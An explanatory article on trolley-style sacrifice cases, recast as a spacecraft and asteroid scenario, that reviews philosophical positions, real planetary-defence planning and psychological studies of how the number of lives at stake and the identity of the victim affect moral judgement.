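# Killing one person to save many from an asteroid: how the stakes and the identity of the victims affect moral judgement

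## What is the spacecraft-asteroid case and what does it test?

Moral philosophers disagree about whether anyone may kill an innocent person to save others. They study the question using sacrifice cases, which are imagined situations in which an agent can save a group of people (the many) only by killing someone else (the one). Two of these cases appear throughout the literature. In one, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy person and transplanting the organs into them, and most people say the surgeon must not. In the other, a runaway tram is heading for five people, and the driver could steer it onto a side track where it would kill one person. Most people say the driver may do so.

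Both cases usually involve saving five lives, and all six people are strangers to the agent. The spacecraft-asteroid case keeps both situations but changes the number of lives at stake and the agent's relationship to the people involved. It tests whether the verdict on the surgeon still holds when a city, or everyone, will otherwise die, and whether it matters who is killed.

### The case

The case combines two older cases in a single story set in space. An asteroid is on a collision course, and a spacecraft, the interceptor, has set out to stop it.

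In the organ version, the interceptor carries a crew of five, a surgeon and a passenger. Only the crew can fly it, and all five are dying of organ failure. The passenger is healthy and has organs that would suit all five. The surgeon asks for them and the passenger refuses. If the surgeon kills the passenger and transplants the organs, the crew recover and stop the asteroid. If not, the crew die and the asteroid continues on its course.

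In the diversion version, nobody is ill. The interceptor can push the asteroid off its path, but only onto one that leads to a capsule with one person in it. The pilot must either push the asteroid, which kills that person, or do nothing and let it hit the larger group.

The case needs some further details, or it would test something else. The agent knows for certain the outcome of each choice and has no third option. The passenger must be able to survive if the surgeon refrains from killing, so the case includes an escape pod that flies itself. Without the pod, the passenger would die along with the crew, and the surgeon would be choosing between killing the passenger sooner and letting all six die. The passenger is not a member of the crew and so never accepted the dangers of the mission. The pilot did not set the asteroid moving, so a pilot who does nothing lets the many die but does not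 kill them.

The stakes, meaning how much is lost if the one lives, have four levels. At the lowest, the five people in danger are the crew in the organ version and the occupants of a module in the asteroid's path in the diversion version. At the higher levels, the asteroid is heading for a space station with 1,000 people aboard, a city of a million, or Earth, with all 8 billion people. The kill-save ratio, the number killed compared with the number saved, goes from 1 to 5 up to 1 to 8 billion. (In the organ version the five crew members are also saved, so the ratio for the station is 1 to 1,005, a difference too small to matter.) The highest level differs in kind because it would also end civilisation and prevent all later generations from existing.

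The person killed may be a stranger, the agent's own child, the person who caused the danger (perhaps by sabotaging an earlier interceptor), or someone about to die anyway, such as a person in a capsule whose air will run out within the hour. Stakes and identity are not quite independent, because if Earth is destroyed, a stranger in an escape pod has nowhere to go and may also be about to die anyway. To keep stakes and identity separate, we can suppose that a small base elsewhere in the solar system can take the survivor in.

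### Where the two versions come from

The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the tram case in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), where she examined when it is permissible to cause a death. She compared two people who must each choose between one life and five. A judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track with five men on it onto a track with one. Foot had first thought of a pilot choosing where to crash an aeroplane, but she used the tram instead to make the parallel closer. She wrote that we say without hesitation that the driver should steer for the one, while most of us would be appalled at the framing. To check whether the corruption of justice explained the difference, she supposed that a private individual kills the innocent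 man and passes him off as the culprit, and found that the horror remained.

Foot also compared two medical cases. Doctors may withhold a scarce drug from a patient who needs the whole supply and give it to five who each need a fifth, but they may not kill someone to make a life-saving serum from the body. Her own explanation was that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver must injure somebody, so he should injure as few people as possible, whereas the judge would injure someone to help others.

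The puzzle arises when two cases have the same harms on each side but most people judge them differently. As Lillehammer points out in *The Trolley Problem*, a recent collection of essays, a single hard choice about a train isn't enough to create it.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem in 1976 and set out the cases at greater length in a 1985 paper, *The Trolley Problem*. In her transplant case, two patients need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. A young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he politely declines. Everyone to whom Thomson had put the case said that the surgeon may not take them anyway. The organ version copies this case, including the refusal.

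Thomson's switch case is the closer model for the diversion version. The driver has fainted, and a passer-by standing next to a switch can turn the trolley away from five people and onto a track with one workman. Thomson thought that the passer-by may do it. If he may, Foot's explanation is in trouble, because the passer-by, unlike the driver, will kill nobody by doing nothing. Like the surgeon, he is choosing between killing one and letting five die. Thomson then moved the passer-by to a footbridge over the track, next to a very heavy man whose body would stop the trolley if he fell in front of it. Everybody she asked said that pushing him would be wrong. One death would save five people in all three cases, but people accept it only at the switch. Why they judge diverting a danger more leniently than using a person's body is a separate question.

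The verdict on the switch is less secure than the verdict on the surgeon. In 2008 Thomson changed her mind and concluded that a passer-by may not turn the trolley either. The philosopher Frances Kamm describes this reversal in *Who Turned the Trolley?* (2013) but still thinks that turning the trolley is permissible. She thinks the same question comes up when someone could redirect a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city towards a country town. The pilot in the diversion version is in the same position as Thomson's passer-by, so anyone who accepts her later arguments should doubt that the pilot may push the asteroid, at least when only five lives depend on it.

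Trolley cases have involved large stakes almost from the start. Thomson's 1976 paper describes two American presidents, whose choices Barnwell (2010) compares in *Trolley Cases and Being “in the Realm”*. President Harry learns that the Russians have launched an atom bomb at New York. He can save the city only by deflecting the bomb onto Worcester, a much smaller city in Massachusetts, and he does. President Irving faces the same attack but cannot deflect the bomb. He can save New York only by dropping an American bomb on Worcester, so that the blast destroys the Russian one, and he does. Worcester is destroyed and New York survives in both cases, but according to Barnwell, people typically accept what Harry does and reject what Irving does.

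Harry's choice is the diversion version at the scale of a city. Irving's matches the organ version less closely, because his plan would work just as well if Worcester were empty, while the surgeon's plan fails without the passenger. Together, the two cases suggest that millions of lives are not by themselves enough to remove the moral difference between diverting a danger and creating a new one. But New York then had nearly 8 million people and Worcester fewer than 200,000, a kill-save ratio of only about 1 to 45, so the cases test large numbers much more than they test lopsided ratios. The verdict was also Thomson's impression of what others would think, not a survey result. A Harvard course handout, *Case Study 2* (2007), collects the phrases she and Foot used to report such verdicts, and the wording for Harry is "Most people, I think, would feel that Harry may act".

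Foot deliberately left the question of numbers open. She wrote that we generally do not think we may kill one innocent person to rescue another, but what we would do "when a great many people were involved is another matter". She also denied having argued that we may never injure one person to help others, whatever the balance of good and evil.

### What the main positions imply

Kamm says philosophers make such cases artificial on purpose, building them "like scientific experiments" so that one theory permits the act and a rival theory forbids it. The theories here differ over whether anything besides the outcome matters and, if so, how much.

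Strict consequentialism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* sets it out, is the view that an act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent would produce a greater balance of good over bad. Utilitarianism is the version that counts only well-being. On either view, if nobody finds out, the recipients all recover and the surgeon's act has no other effects, then five lives outweigh one and the surgeon must kill, even at the bottom step.

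Most people find that conclusion abominable, and consequentialists have answered in several ways. Some accept it and say that our intuitions evolved for normal situations, so we should not trust them in one this strange. Others count a killing as worse than a death, so whether to kill depends on how many lives it would save. If, for example, one killing is as bad as a hundred deaths, the surgeon must let the five die, but someone who can save the station by killing the passenger must do so.

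Rule consequentialists judge an act by the rule that permits it. If people generally accepted that doctors may take organs without consent, doctors would make bad judgements and patients would avoid hospitals, so the better rule forbids it. This reply is reasonable for an ordinary hospital, but it seems weaker when an asteroid threatens Earth, because a rule that allowed such a killing only to save everyone alive would keep few people away from hospitals.

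Most opponents of consequentialism believe in constraints. A constraint is a moral ban on a kind of act, such as killing an innocent person, that holds even when the act would do more good. Kamm stresses that a constraint doesn't just weigh heavily against the greater good but takes priority over it, so we may pursue the greater good only in ways that respect the constraint. Thomson makes a similar point by borrowing the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that rights "trump" utilities, a metaphor from the card game bridge. The ban applies even to killing in order to prevent killings, so someone who accepts it may refuse to kill an innocent person even when that is the only way to stop other people from killing more of them. A consequentialist, as Rawling explains in *Deontology*, may have to kill in that case.

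Absolutism is the view that the constraint against killing the innocent holds whatever the stakes. An absolutist surgeon would let everyone on Earth die rather than kill the passenger. The most common objection is that absolutists must allow catastrophes that one forbidden act would certainly prevent. Cook (2017), in a master's thesis, notes that some absolutists accept this implication and argue that it does not refute their view, while others adopt what he calls moderate deontology.

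Threshold deontology is a view of that moderate kind, on which the constraint holds only until the stakes pass some level. A threshold deontologist can agree with the absolutist about the five patients and with the consequentialist about Earth. But they then have to say where the level lies and why, and the main dispute over the view is whether anyone can.

| | Organ version, 5 lives | Organ version, 8 billion lives | Diversion version, 5 lives |
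| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consequentialism (simple form) | Kill | Kill | Divert |
| Absolutism | Do not kill | Do not kill | Depends on whether the ban covers diverting |
| Threshold deontology | Do not kill | Kill, if the level is lower than this | Depends on whether the ban covers diverting |

The hospital case on its own cannot tell an absolutist from a threshold deontologist, because both refuse. Only the higher steps separate them.

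The victim's identity divides the positions differently. Classic utilitarians give equal benefits equal weight, so the surgeon's own child counts as one person. Many of their opponents think that parents have special duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the common view that a parent may save his or her own child even at the cost of not saving two others. If the passenger is the surgeon's child, that duty and the constraint both count against killing at the bottom step. The hard case is for a threshold deontologist who would have killed a stranger at the top step.

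Someone about to die anyway has less to lose, which matters directly to a consequentialist. Foot, who was not a consequentialist, reached a similar conclusion. In a story she took from other philosophers, rising water traps a party of cavers behind a fat man who is stuck in the exit, and they have a stick of dynamite. If his head is inside the cave, he will drown with the rest. Foot thought it reasonable to blow him out in that case, because he would die either way and the others could be saved.

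The disagreement is reversed when the passenger is a saboteur. A consequentialist considers only future effects, so what the passenger did before the flight gives no reason to choose that person unless the choice would change what happens next, for instance by deterring other saboteurs. Many people would think that the passenger's wrongdoing had already removed some of the protection a stranger has, a loss philosophers call liability. In one version of Thomson's switch case, the wrongdoers are the five people whom turning the trolley would save. They are Mafia members dressed as workmen, who have tied the one workman to the side track in the hope that a passer-by will turn the trolley onto him. Thomson thinks it would then be morally preferable for the trolley to hit the five.

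## Does it matter how the one person comes to be killed?

In both the transplant and trolley cases, either one stranger dies or five people do, but people judge the cases very differently. The legal scholar John Mikhail found that 92 per cent of a varied group of subjects called the transplant wrong, while 90 per cent would permit diverting the trolley, as Nye (2014) notes in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*.

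Since the numbers are equal, any justification for the gap must come from how the one person dies. Philosophers have mostly looked for one in the doctrine of doing and allowing, the doctrine of double effect, and the ban on using a person as a means.

### Doing harm and allowing it

According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, harming someone is harder to justify than failing to protect someone from the same harm. Foot's version is that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help.

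A surgeon who operates kills the passenger, who would otherwise have lived. A surgeon who refrains only allows the crew to die of organ failure. The doctrine therefore counts against operating, and five lives seem too few to outweigh that. But the pilot, like the passer-by at the switch, must also choose between killing one and letting five die. So the doctrine alone cannot explain why most people excuse the pilot, and on a strict reading it implies that both acts are wrong.

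The agent's own responsibility for the danger may matter. Thomson tested this by supposing that the surgeon caused the organ failures by carelessly giving five people the wrong chemical. If they die now, the surgeon will have killed five, and killing five is worse than killing one. She still thought that the surgeon must not kill the healthy person for organs, even if the surgeon had poisoned the five for an inheritance and since repented. Kamm similarly thinks that Foot's driver may turn the tram but may not press a button that tips a heavy man off a bridge into its path, although that would also mean killing one instead of five.

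Thomson's later view, that a passer-by may not turn the trolley, accepts what the doctrine implies about the pilot. She argued for it by adding a third option, in which the pilot could steer the asteroid into the interceptor and die alone. Morality does not demand that. But Thomson thought that a pilot who is unwilling to die to save the many may not kill somebody else to save them, even when the third option is unavailable. Kamm replies that imposing a loss on people is different from demanding that they volunteer for it. She thinks someone may put a shield around five people, knowing that the trolley will glance off it and kill a sixth, even if they would not put it up when doing so meant their own death. Nye shares Thomson's conclusion but doubts that her argument will persuade anyone who starts out believing that diverting is permissible.

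Fiona Woollard, a contributor to the collection Lillehammer edited, draws the more modest conclusion that trolley cases do not undermine the distinction between doing and allowing, but show that we need other distinctions too.

### Intending a death and foreseeing it

The doctrine of double effect, which has a long history in Roman Catholic ethics, distinguishes harms an agent intends from harms the agent only foresees. It holds that intending a death is wrong, even as a means to something good, but that a great enough good can justify an act the agent knows will cause a death as a side effect.

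The surgeon kills the passenger as a step in saving the crew. The pilot's push causes the death in the capsule, but that death does not help save anyone. The doctrine therefore matches the majority's verdict on both versions, which the distinction between doing and allowing could not do.

A case of Foot's poses a problem for the doctrine. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, who cannot be moved. The fumes do nothing to help the five, so this death is as much a side effect as the one in the capsule. Foot and Thomson both thought it would be wrong for the hospital to make the gas, and if they are right, the doctrine permits too much.

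It may also forbid too little. A surgeon could claim to intend only the removal of the organs, since the plan would work just as well if the passenger somehow survived without them. The philosopher Warren Quinn tried to fix this by asking whether the agent intends to involve the victim in something the agent knows will harm them. The surgeon plainly intends this, but the pilot does not. Quinn's version is an improvement, but it doesn't change the result in the gas case.

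Another objection is that we can learn a good deal about an agent from their intentions, but much less about whether their act is permissible. Kamm imagines a driver who turns the trolley away from the five only because the man on the other track is his enemy. She thinks turning it is permissible, even though his reason is ugly.

### Using a person, and the loop

Immanuel Kant wrote that we must never treat a human being as a means only. That seems to be exactly what is wrong with taking the organs, and Thomson gave a usable test for it. An agent uses one person to save five only if they could not have saved the five had that person vanished just beforehand. The crew would die if the passenger vanished, but if the person in the capsule vanished, the pilot could still push the asteroid and save everybody.

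Thomson then built a case to challenge the test. In her loop variant, the side track curves round and rejoins the main track on the far side of the five. The man on the side track is heavy enough to stop the trolley. If he were not there, it would run round the loop and kill the five from the other direction. So whoever turns the trolley needs him, just as the surgeon needs the passenger. In the space version, the asteroid's new path would curve back towards the module, but the asteroid would hit the capsule first and break up. Thomson admitted that some people feel more uncomfortable about the loop, but she did not believe that an extra bit of track could make a major moral difference. If she is right, one may sometimes use a person in this sense, and the ban cannot explain why the surgeon must not operate. The gas case raises the opposite problem, since the hospital uses nobody and the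 ban therefore does not rule out what it does.

Kamm prefers a finer distinction to simply holding that turning the trolley on the loop is wrong. In her view, the agent turns the trolley to get it away from the five, and the turn itself creates the danger that it will come back. The agent may take advantage of the fact that the man's body will remove this new danger, but may not give the trolley an extra push that isn't needed to get it away from the five, just to make sure it hits him.

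Thomson's 1985 solution combined two conditions. The passer-by saves the five by making the thing that threatens them threaten the one instead, and does so by means that do not themselves infringe the one's rights. Turning a trolley meets the second condition because it would wrong nobody if the trolley somehow missed, whereas shoving a man off a footbridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt. The pilot meets both conditions. Thomson's own examples of things one might deflect included a trolley, a boulder and an avalanche. The surgeon, who cannot shift organ failure from the crew to the passenger, meets neither. Thomson conceded, though, that it was not clear to her why redirecting an existing danger should be specially exempt.

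### How people in 42 countries answered

The loop case matters to psychologists too, because it separates two features of the footbridge case. One person's body stops the trolley in both cases, but the agent pushes someone only in the footbridge case.

For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected answers to the switch, loop and footbridge cases from 70,000 visitors to Moral Machine, a website their team had built to study the ethics of self-driving cars. Each visitor saw all three cases in random order, in one of ten languages, and chose what "the man in blue" should do. The researchers kept only countries with at least 200 complete sets of answers.

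| Case | Country average choosing to sacrifice the one | How the one dies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch | 81% | The boxcar hits the one on a side track |
| Loop | 72% | The same, but the one's body also stops the boxcar |
| Footbridge | 51% | The man in blue pushes the one into its path |

The order was the same in every country. The gap between switch and loop was small and varied little between countries with large samples. The gap between loop and footbridge was about twice as big and varied much more, which suggests that culture influences judgements about pushing more strongly. People endorsed the sacrifice more in countries where it is easy to find new friends and partners. Awad and colleagues suggest that where relationships are hard to replace, people avoid endorsing the sacrifice because it makes them look untrustworthy.

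The sample was far from representative. Of the roughly 20,000 people who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were younger than 32 and 73 per cent had been to college. This could easily inflate the overall willingness to sacrifice, but it less easily explains why the order was the same in 42 countries. Acceptance of sacrifice was also high in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a horticultural population in Nicaragua, so the willingness is not limited to educated internet users.

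The survey supports treating the diversion version of the spacecraft case as the easier one to accept, and it suggests that using a person's body makes some difference even when nobody touches them. It is weaker evidence about the organ version. Half of the respondents would push the man off the footbridge, whereas only a small minority of Mikhail's subjects accepted the transplant. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the footbridge case seems to fall between diversion and transplant rather than being equivalent to the transplant.

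### Can any principle separate the surgeon from the pilot?

Nye thinks the search for a principle is hopeless. He starts from the ordinary trolley case and changes one detail at a time until, after eleven steps, he reaches the transplant case. He claims that no step makes a moral difference.

The first changes are mechanical. Diverting the trolley from the five causes a different trolley to hit the one, then separate pieces of track replace a single piece, and then the trolley that kills the one starts from rest. In the next case, a missile is aimed at five children, and the button that destroys it also drops bombs on a sixth child's house, killing him by setting off chemicals in his basement. In the case after that, the bombs crush him, and in the sixth, one big bomb destroys both the missile and his house. In the seventh, the agent sets off an explosion over a hospital so that the missile's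 crew will believe they have lost a child they care about and surrender. There is a child inside, but not the one they think. In the eighth, it is the child they care about, and in the ninth, they must see the body before they will surrender. In the tenth, a sensor will stop the launch only if the child's organs are gone, so the agent shoots them out, and in the eleventh, the agent transplants them.

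Nye tests each step by adding a choice. If one step marked the boundary between permissible and forbidden killing, then an agent who could save five either by killing two people in the permissible way or by killing one in the forbidden way ought to kill the two. Nye asks how anyone could explain this to the parents of the two by saying, for instance, that the other method would have used a different section of track. He also considers whether small differences could add up over the eleven steps. If they did, at least one of them should justify exposing an extra child to a one-in-eleven risk of death, or shortening that child's remaining 77 years of life by seven, but he finds none that could.

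If he is right, with five lives at stake either the surgeon may operate or the pilot may not push the asteroid. Nye leans towards thinking the pilot would be wrong to push it. He finds it plausible that a benefit gained at someone's expense is a weaker reason to act, and the five in the module benefit at the expense of the person in the capsule. He would make an exception only for a vastly greater good.

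Kamm has given the most detailed defence of a distinction between ways of killing the one. Nye's article attacks the version in her 2007 book *Intricate Ethics*. Her Tanner lectures of 2013 came out before his article and do not answer it directly, but they contain a reply of sorts. Her Principle of Permissible Harm concerns the causal relation between the good and the harm. When the trolley turns, its moving away from the five is their being free of it, rather than a cause of their being free, so the harm to the one comes from the rescue itself. A bomb that blows the trolley off the track is only a tool for bringing the rescue about, and if its blast kills a bystander, the harm comes from the tool. Kamm thinks that the agent may turn the trolley but may not set off the bomb. The pilot's push is like the turn, since a single movement takes the asteroid out of the module's path and towards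 the capsule, whereas the surgeon kills to get a tool for the rescue.

Kamm suggests that this reflects two ways of treating people. In a permissible diversion, the one replaces the five as the person in danger, which she calls substitution. In the transplant, the agent subordinates the one to the five. Nye replies that these are impressive labels for a causal detail that matters no more than skin colour. He adds that the good that justifies turning the trolley is the years of life the five go on to have, not the turning itself. Kamm had already conceded that, strictly, the turn amounts only to the first moment of their safety. She also describes a counterexample to her principle as stated. A second threat, a runaway tractor, is heading for the five, and the turning trolley happens to press a switch that stops it. Turning the trolley still seems permissible, although the turn alone does not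 yet make the five safe.

Much of the dispute is about Nye's choice between killing two people and killing one, because Kamm accepts the result that Nye calls indefensible. She imagines a driver who can either turn his trolley onto a track where it will knock two people off a bridge or use a switch to drop one man in front of it. She holds that he may be permitted to kill the two but not the one. Nye accepts something similar elsewhere, when he says a doctor should let two children die of organ failure rather than save them and then kill a different child to rescue five others. So he can't object to every principle that leads to an extra death, only to those whose reasons look trivial once stated. His case is very strong for the early steps, about tracks and trolleys. It is weaker at the eighth, ninth and tenth, where the plan comes to depend on the child and then on what happens to the child's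 body. Someone who thinks this matters will reject the argument there without feeling foolish.

### What a real deflection does

Nye also suggests, following the philosopher Peter Unger, that diverting seems acceptable because we picture all six people on the tracks as a group who share a trolley problem. We might judge differently if the only way to stop the trolley were to ram it with another one, so that both rolled down a hill and crushed a man asleep in a hammock in his yard. If this is right, our judgement of deflecting an asteroid may depend on whether the people it endangers seem more like the workman on the side track or the man in the hammock.

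A spacecraft that strikes an asteroid years before impact changes its speed slightly, so that it reaches the Earth's orbit a little early or late. The Earth moves along that orbit at about 30 kilometres per second and covers its own diameter in about seven minutes, so a delay of a few minutes can turn a hit into a miss. As a rule of thumb, a push of one centimetre per second along the asteroid's path, ten years before impact, shifts it by about 9,000 kilometres, which is more than the Earth's radius. A smaller push moves the point of impact without preventing it. When NASA's DART spacecraft hit the small asteroid Dimorphos in 2022, it changed its speed by roughly 2.7 millimetres per second. The same change ten years before an impact would shift an asteroid by only about 2,500 kilometres.

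Astronomers usually know an asteroid's path much better than its exact position along that path, so the places it might hit form a narrow strip across the globe, called the risk corridor. A push along the path mostly changes when the asteroid arrives, which moves the predicted impact point along roughly the same strip and, if the push is large enough, off the Earth. If the push is too small, the asteroid hits people further along the strip who had been safe.

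This is close to the diversion version. The object that threatened one group now threatens another, and the rescue would work as well if nobody lived along the corridor. Double effect, the means principle and Thomson's exemption can all permit it, while the doctrine of doing and allowing counts against it, as it does against the pilot. But the agency aims for a complete miss, so it exposes the people further along to a risk of death rather than certain death. They may also have been in the corridor from the start, when nobody knew where the asteroid would land, which makes them seem less like the man in the hammock. William FitzPatrick, in Lillehammer's collection, defends turning the trolley by appealing to reasonable norms for sharing risks in public spaces, and that argument seems to fit a corridor fairly well.

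Kamm thinks that the person on the side track may send the trolley back, even though turning it towards him was permissible. By the same reasoning, a country could claim a right to push back an asteroid that had been deflected towards it.

Official planners have to deal with the same problem. In proposals to the United Nations in 2008, the Association of Space Explorers, the professional body of astronauts and cosmonauts, treated the transfer of risk between populations as an inherent part of deflection and called for governments to agree in advance on how to decide. Two international groups followed, the International Asteroid Warning Network and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies discuss possible missions. A mission can also go wrong if a fragment breaks off the asteroid. In a 2019 exercise at the Planetary Defense Conference, spacecraft pushed an imaginary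 asteroid away from Denver, but a fragment destroyed New York.

These groups responded to a real asteroid, 2024 YR4. On 29 January 2025 the warning network announced that the asteroid, about 40 to 90 metres across, had a more than one per cent chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. The corridor of possible impact sites ran from the eastern Pacific through northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia. If observers had then placed the impact in West Africa, a weak push could have moved it towards Colombia or towards India, depending on the direction. NASA's estimate of the chance peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February, and within a week new observations had reduced it to almost zero. The advisory group had met in Vienna earlier in February and chosen to wait for better data before recommending a mission, so no agency had to decide which way to push.

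## How do people's judgements change as more lives are at stake?

In the surveys described so far, one death saves five people, and the researchers varied how the one dies. Other experimenters have varied how many people the killing saves, which helps show whether everyone holds one of the two simplest moral positions. Strict consequentialists would have the surgeon kill the passenger to save five or more people, while absolutists would reject the killing however many it saved. If everyone held one of these views, the share of people who accept the killing would be the same at every number.

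People become more willing to accept killing one person when it saves more lives, but the increase is often modest, and most of the experiments involve far fewer lives than a city's population.

### Billions of lives, and twenty

One of the earliest experiments used the largest stakes. Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, tested whether emotion alone explains why people accept diverting a train onto one person but not pushing a stranger in front of it. In two experiments they rewrote the cases to remove most of the emotional force, and participants still judged them differently. They concluded that people also consult rules. In a third experiment they asked separately whether an act breaks a moral rule and whether it is wrong, all things considered.

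In one case, a virus will escape into the atmosphere and kill billions of people unless someone pushes a heavy man off a footbridge. *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* (Bartels, 2008) reports that 68 per cent of participants said that pushing him would break a moral rule, but only 24 per cent said that it would be wrong, all things considered.

So at least 44 per cent thought the push would break a rule and yet not be wrong. This view fits threshold deontology but not absolutism. A consequentialist could give the same two answers, though, by treating the rule as a rule of thumb that usually leads to good results. The case is also a flawed test of stakes, because a virus that kills billions may well kill the man on the bridge too, and many people find it easier to sacrifice someone who will die anyway.

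Bartels raised the stakes much less in his own experiment. He gave 71 undergraduates 14 dilemmas, each with three versions. In the standard version, six people would die unless the participant harmed one person. In the "catastrophe" version, the group had 20 people. The vivid version kept the six but added a description of the harm, such as a baby writhing as the participant smothers her to keep soldiers from finding the group. Each participant judged all 14 dilemmas but saw only one version of each. Bartels converted the answers into scores from 0, a firm refusal, to 1, a firm yes.

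The average score was 0.45 for the standard stories and 0.54 when 20 people were in danger. Of the 71 participants, 48 were more willing to do harm in the catastrophe stories. The average fell to 0.37 in the vivid versions, so adding a sentence or two about the victim's suffering lowered the score about as much as putting 14 more lives at stake raised it.

The story affected scores more than either change did. Among the standard versions, scores ran from 0.07 for a plane crash to 0.73 for the passer-by at the switch. The transplant case, on which the organ version is modelled, scored 0.13 with the smaller group and 0.18 with 20. The score for pushing a man off a footbridge rose from 0.10 to 0.27. These single-story figures are rough, since only about two dozen people judged each version. In two of the 14 stories, the score fell slightly with the larger group. Still, the figures give no sign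 that saving 20 lives comes close to making the surgeon's act acceptable to most people.

When researchers compare stories with different numbers of lives at stake, they can mistake the effect of some other difference for an effect of the numbers. Partly for this reason, *Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014) revised 46 dilemmas from earlier experiments. In one older story, a participant could save a city by pushing a foreman into an overheating nuclear reactor, but the story hinted that the plant had not met its safety requirements. Participants might have sacrificed the foreman more readily because they blamed him, so Christensen and colleagues removed the hint.

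They also sorted the dilemmas by the number of people saved: 5 to 10, 11 to 50, 100 to 150, and thousands or "masses". They expected people to accept the sacrifice more readily as the number rose, but noted that the number wouldn't matter to anyone whose judgement was purely deontological, meaning based only on duties and constraints. They left the analysis to others, so the set can be used to study the effect of stakes but doesn't show what that effect is. To study it, a researcher would still have to vary the number within each story, because the four groups contain different stories.

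### Does accepting the sacrifice take effort?

Much of this research responds to the dual-process model of the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues. On this model, people have a quick emotional reaction against killing, and they accept the sacrifice only when slower, more effortful reasoning overrides that reaction. Anything that interferes with reasoning should therefore make them less willing to accept it. According to Białek and De Neys (*Dual processes and moral conflict*, 2017), time limits and demanding side tasks sometimes have this effect.

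Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014) tested whether mental load and time pressure still affect people's judgements when one death saves far more people. *Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism* reports three experiments. In the first, participants judged dilemmas with different kill-save ratios under high or low mental load. In the other two, they answered either at their own pace or under time pressure. When one death would save 500 people, participants accepted the killing more often, and neither load nor time pressure affected their judgements any longer.

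This is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the dual-process model, in which accepting a killing takes mental effort. The emotional reaction may still come first, but 500 lives may be such an obvious reason to accept the killing that people need very little thought to override that reaction. Alternatively, people may respond to the numbers as quickly as they respond to the killing, and a large enough number may immediately outweigh it. Trémolière and Bonnefon discuss both kinds of explanation.

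In some of their stories, however, everyone would die if nobody acted, including the person whom the agent could kill, as Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond killing one to save five*. The agent would only be bringing that death forward a little, so the effect of having 500 lives at stake may be weaker when the person killed is a healthy passenger with an escape pod.

In *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas*, Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo (2019) varied the number of lives saved, up to 100,000, and separately varied whether the victim would die anyway. They ran three studies, with 100, 80 and 284 participants. In every story the agent had to kill someone through contact or bodily force as a means of saving others, and participants rated the killing on a four-point scale from "totally wrong" to "totally right".

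- In Shark, one death saves five people.
- In Dam, it saves 100,000.
- In Boat, it saves five, but the victim will die anyway.
- In Grenade, it saves five, and the victim is the person threatening them.
- In Virus, it saves 100,000, and the victim will die anyway.

Approval fell into three distinct levels, with Shark lowest, Dam and Boat in the middle, and Grenade and Virus highest. Saving 100,000 people instead of five raised approval only to the same level as learning that the victim was doomed. People approved more of killing a guilty person to save five than of killing an innocent person to save 100,000. The stories also differed in other ways, so little can be read into the exact gaps in approval.

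Rosas and colleagues also asked participants how conflicted they felt. Conflict was lowest at the top of the scale and highest in the middle, where Dam was. Shark seemed to cause less conflict than the middle cases, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Many participants evidently felt torn even with 100,000 lives at stake.

In the study with 80 people, Rosas and colleagues timed the answers. Across all the stories, participants who approved of the killing took no longer than those who condemned it, contrary to what the dual-process model predicts. Approving took longer in Shark, but condemning took longer in Grenade. People seem to slow down when they go against the answer that the case favours, whichever answer that is. In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues welcome this conclusion but object that some of the features Rosas and colleagues added, unlike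 the number of lives, have nothing to do with how much good the killing does.

In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) raised the stakes in two moral dilemmas and found that people relied less on a general rule and more on a method of judgement that takes greater effort. This may be compatible with Trémolière and Bonnefon's result, though at first it seems to be the reverse. A single case can have both high stakes, which give people a reason to think harder, and a lopsided ratio of lives saved to lives lost, which makes the thinking easier.

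### Is it the ratio or the number of extra lives?

People who take the numbers into account might consider the difference between the number saved and the number killed, or the ratio between them. Killing 99 people to save 100 and killing one to save two both leave one more person alive, but the ratio of saved to killed is about one in the first case and two in the second.

Ryazanov and colleagues recruited participants online and showed each of them one version of a short story in which a man's plan to save people from a terrorist attack works only if one or more bystanders die. Participants rated whether he should carry out the plan, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should). The first study included 110 participants, after the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check.

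The average rating was −2.23 for killing 99 to save 100, 0.11 for killing one to save two, and 2.20 for killing one to save 100. Participants rated the first two plans quite differently, although each saves one more life than it takes.

A second study compared killing 1 person to save 2, 10 to save 20, and 100 to save 200. Its 135 participants rated the three plans almost the same. If they had been counting extra lives, approval should have climbed steeply, since the net gain rises from one life to 100. The researchers then repeated the test on 129 people with a more detailed story, in which someone has accidentally fired a missile at a house. Bob can destroy the missile with a rocket, but the explosion will kill people standing in a field underneath. The table gives the share of participants in each study who rated the act above zero.

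| Killed and saved | Terrorist attack | Missile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 for 100 | 27% | not tested |
| 1 for 2 | 48% (first study), 49% (second) | 80% |
| 10 for 20 | 48% | 80% |
| 100 for 200 | 59% | 77% |
| 1 for 100 | 80% | not tested |

Ryazanov and colleagues concede that their second round of studies could have detected only a fairly large effect, so it may have missed a small preference for saving more people in total. But any such effect must be much smaller than the effect of the ratio. They also suggest that judging by ratio might be sensible, because killing 100 to save 200 looks like trading one life for two a hundred times over.

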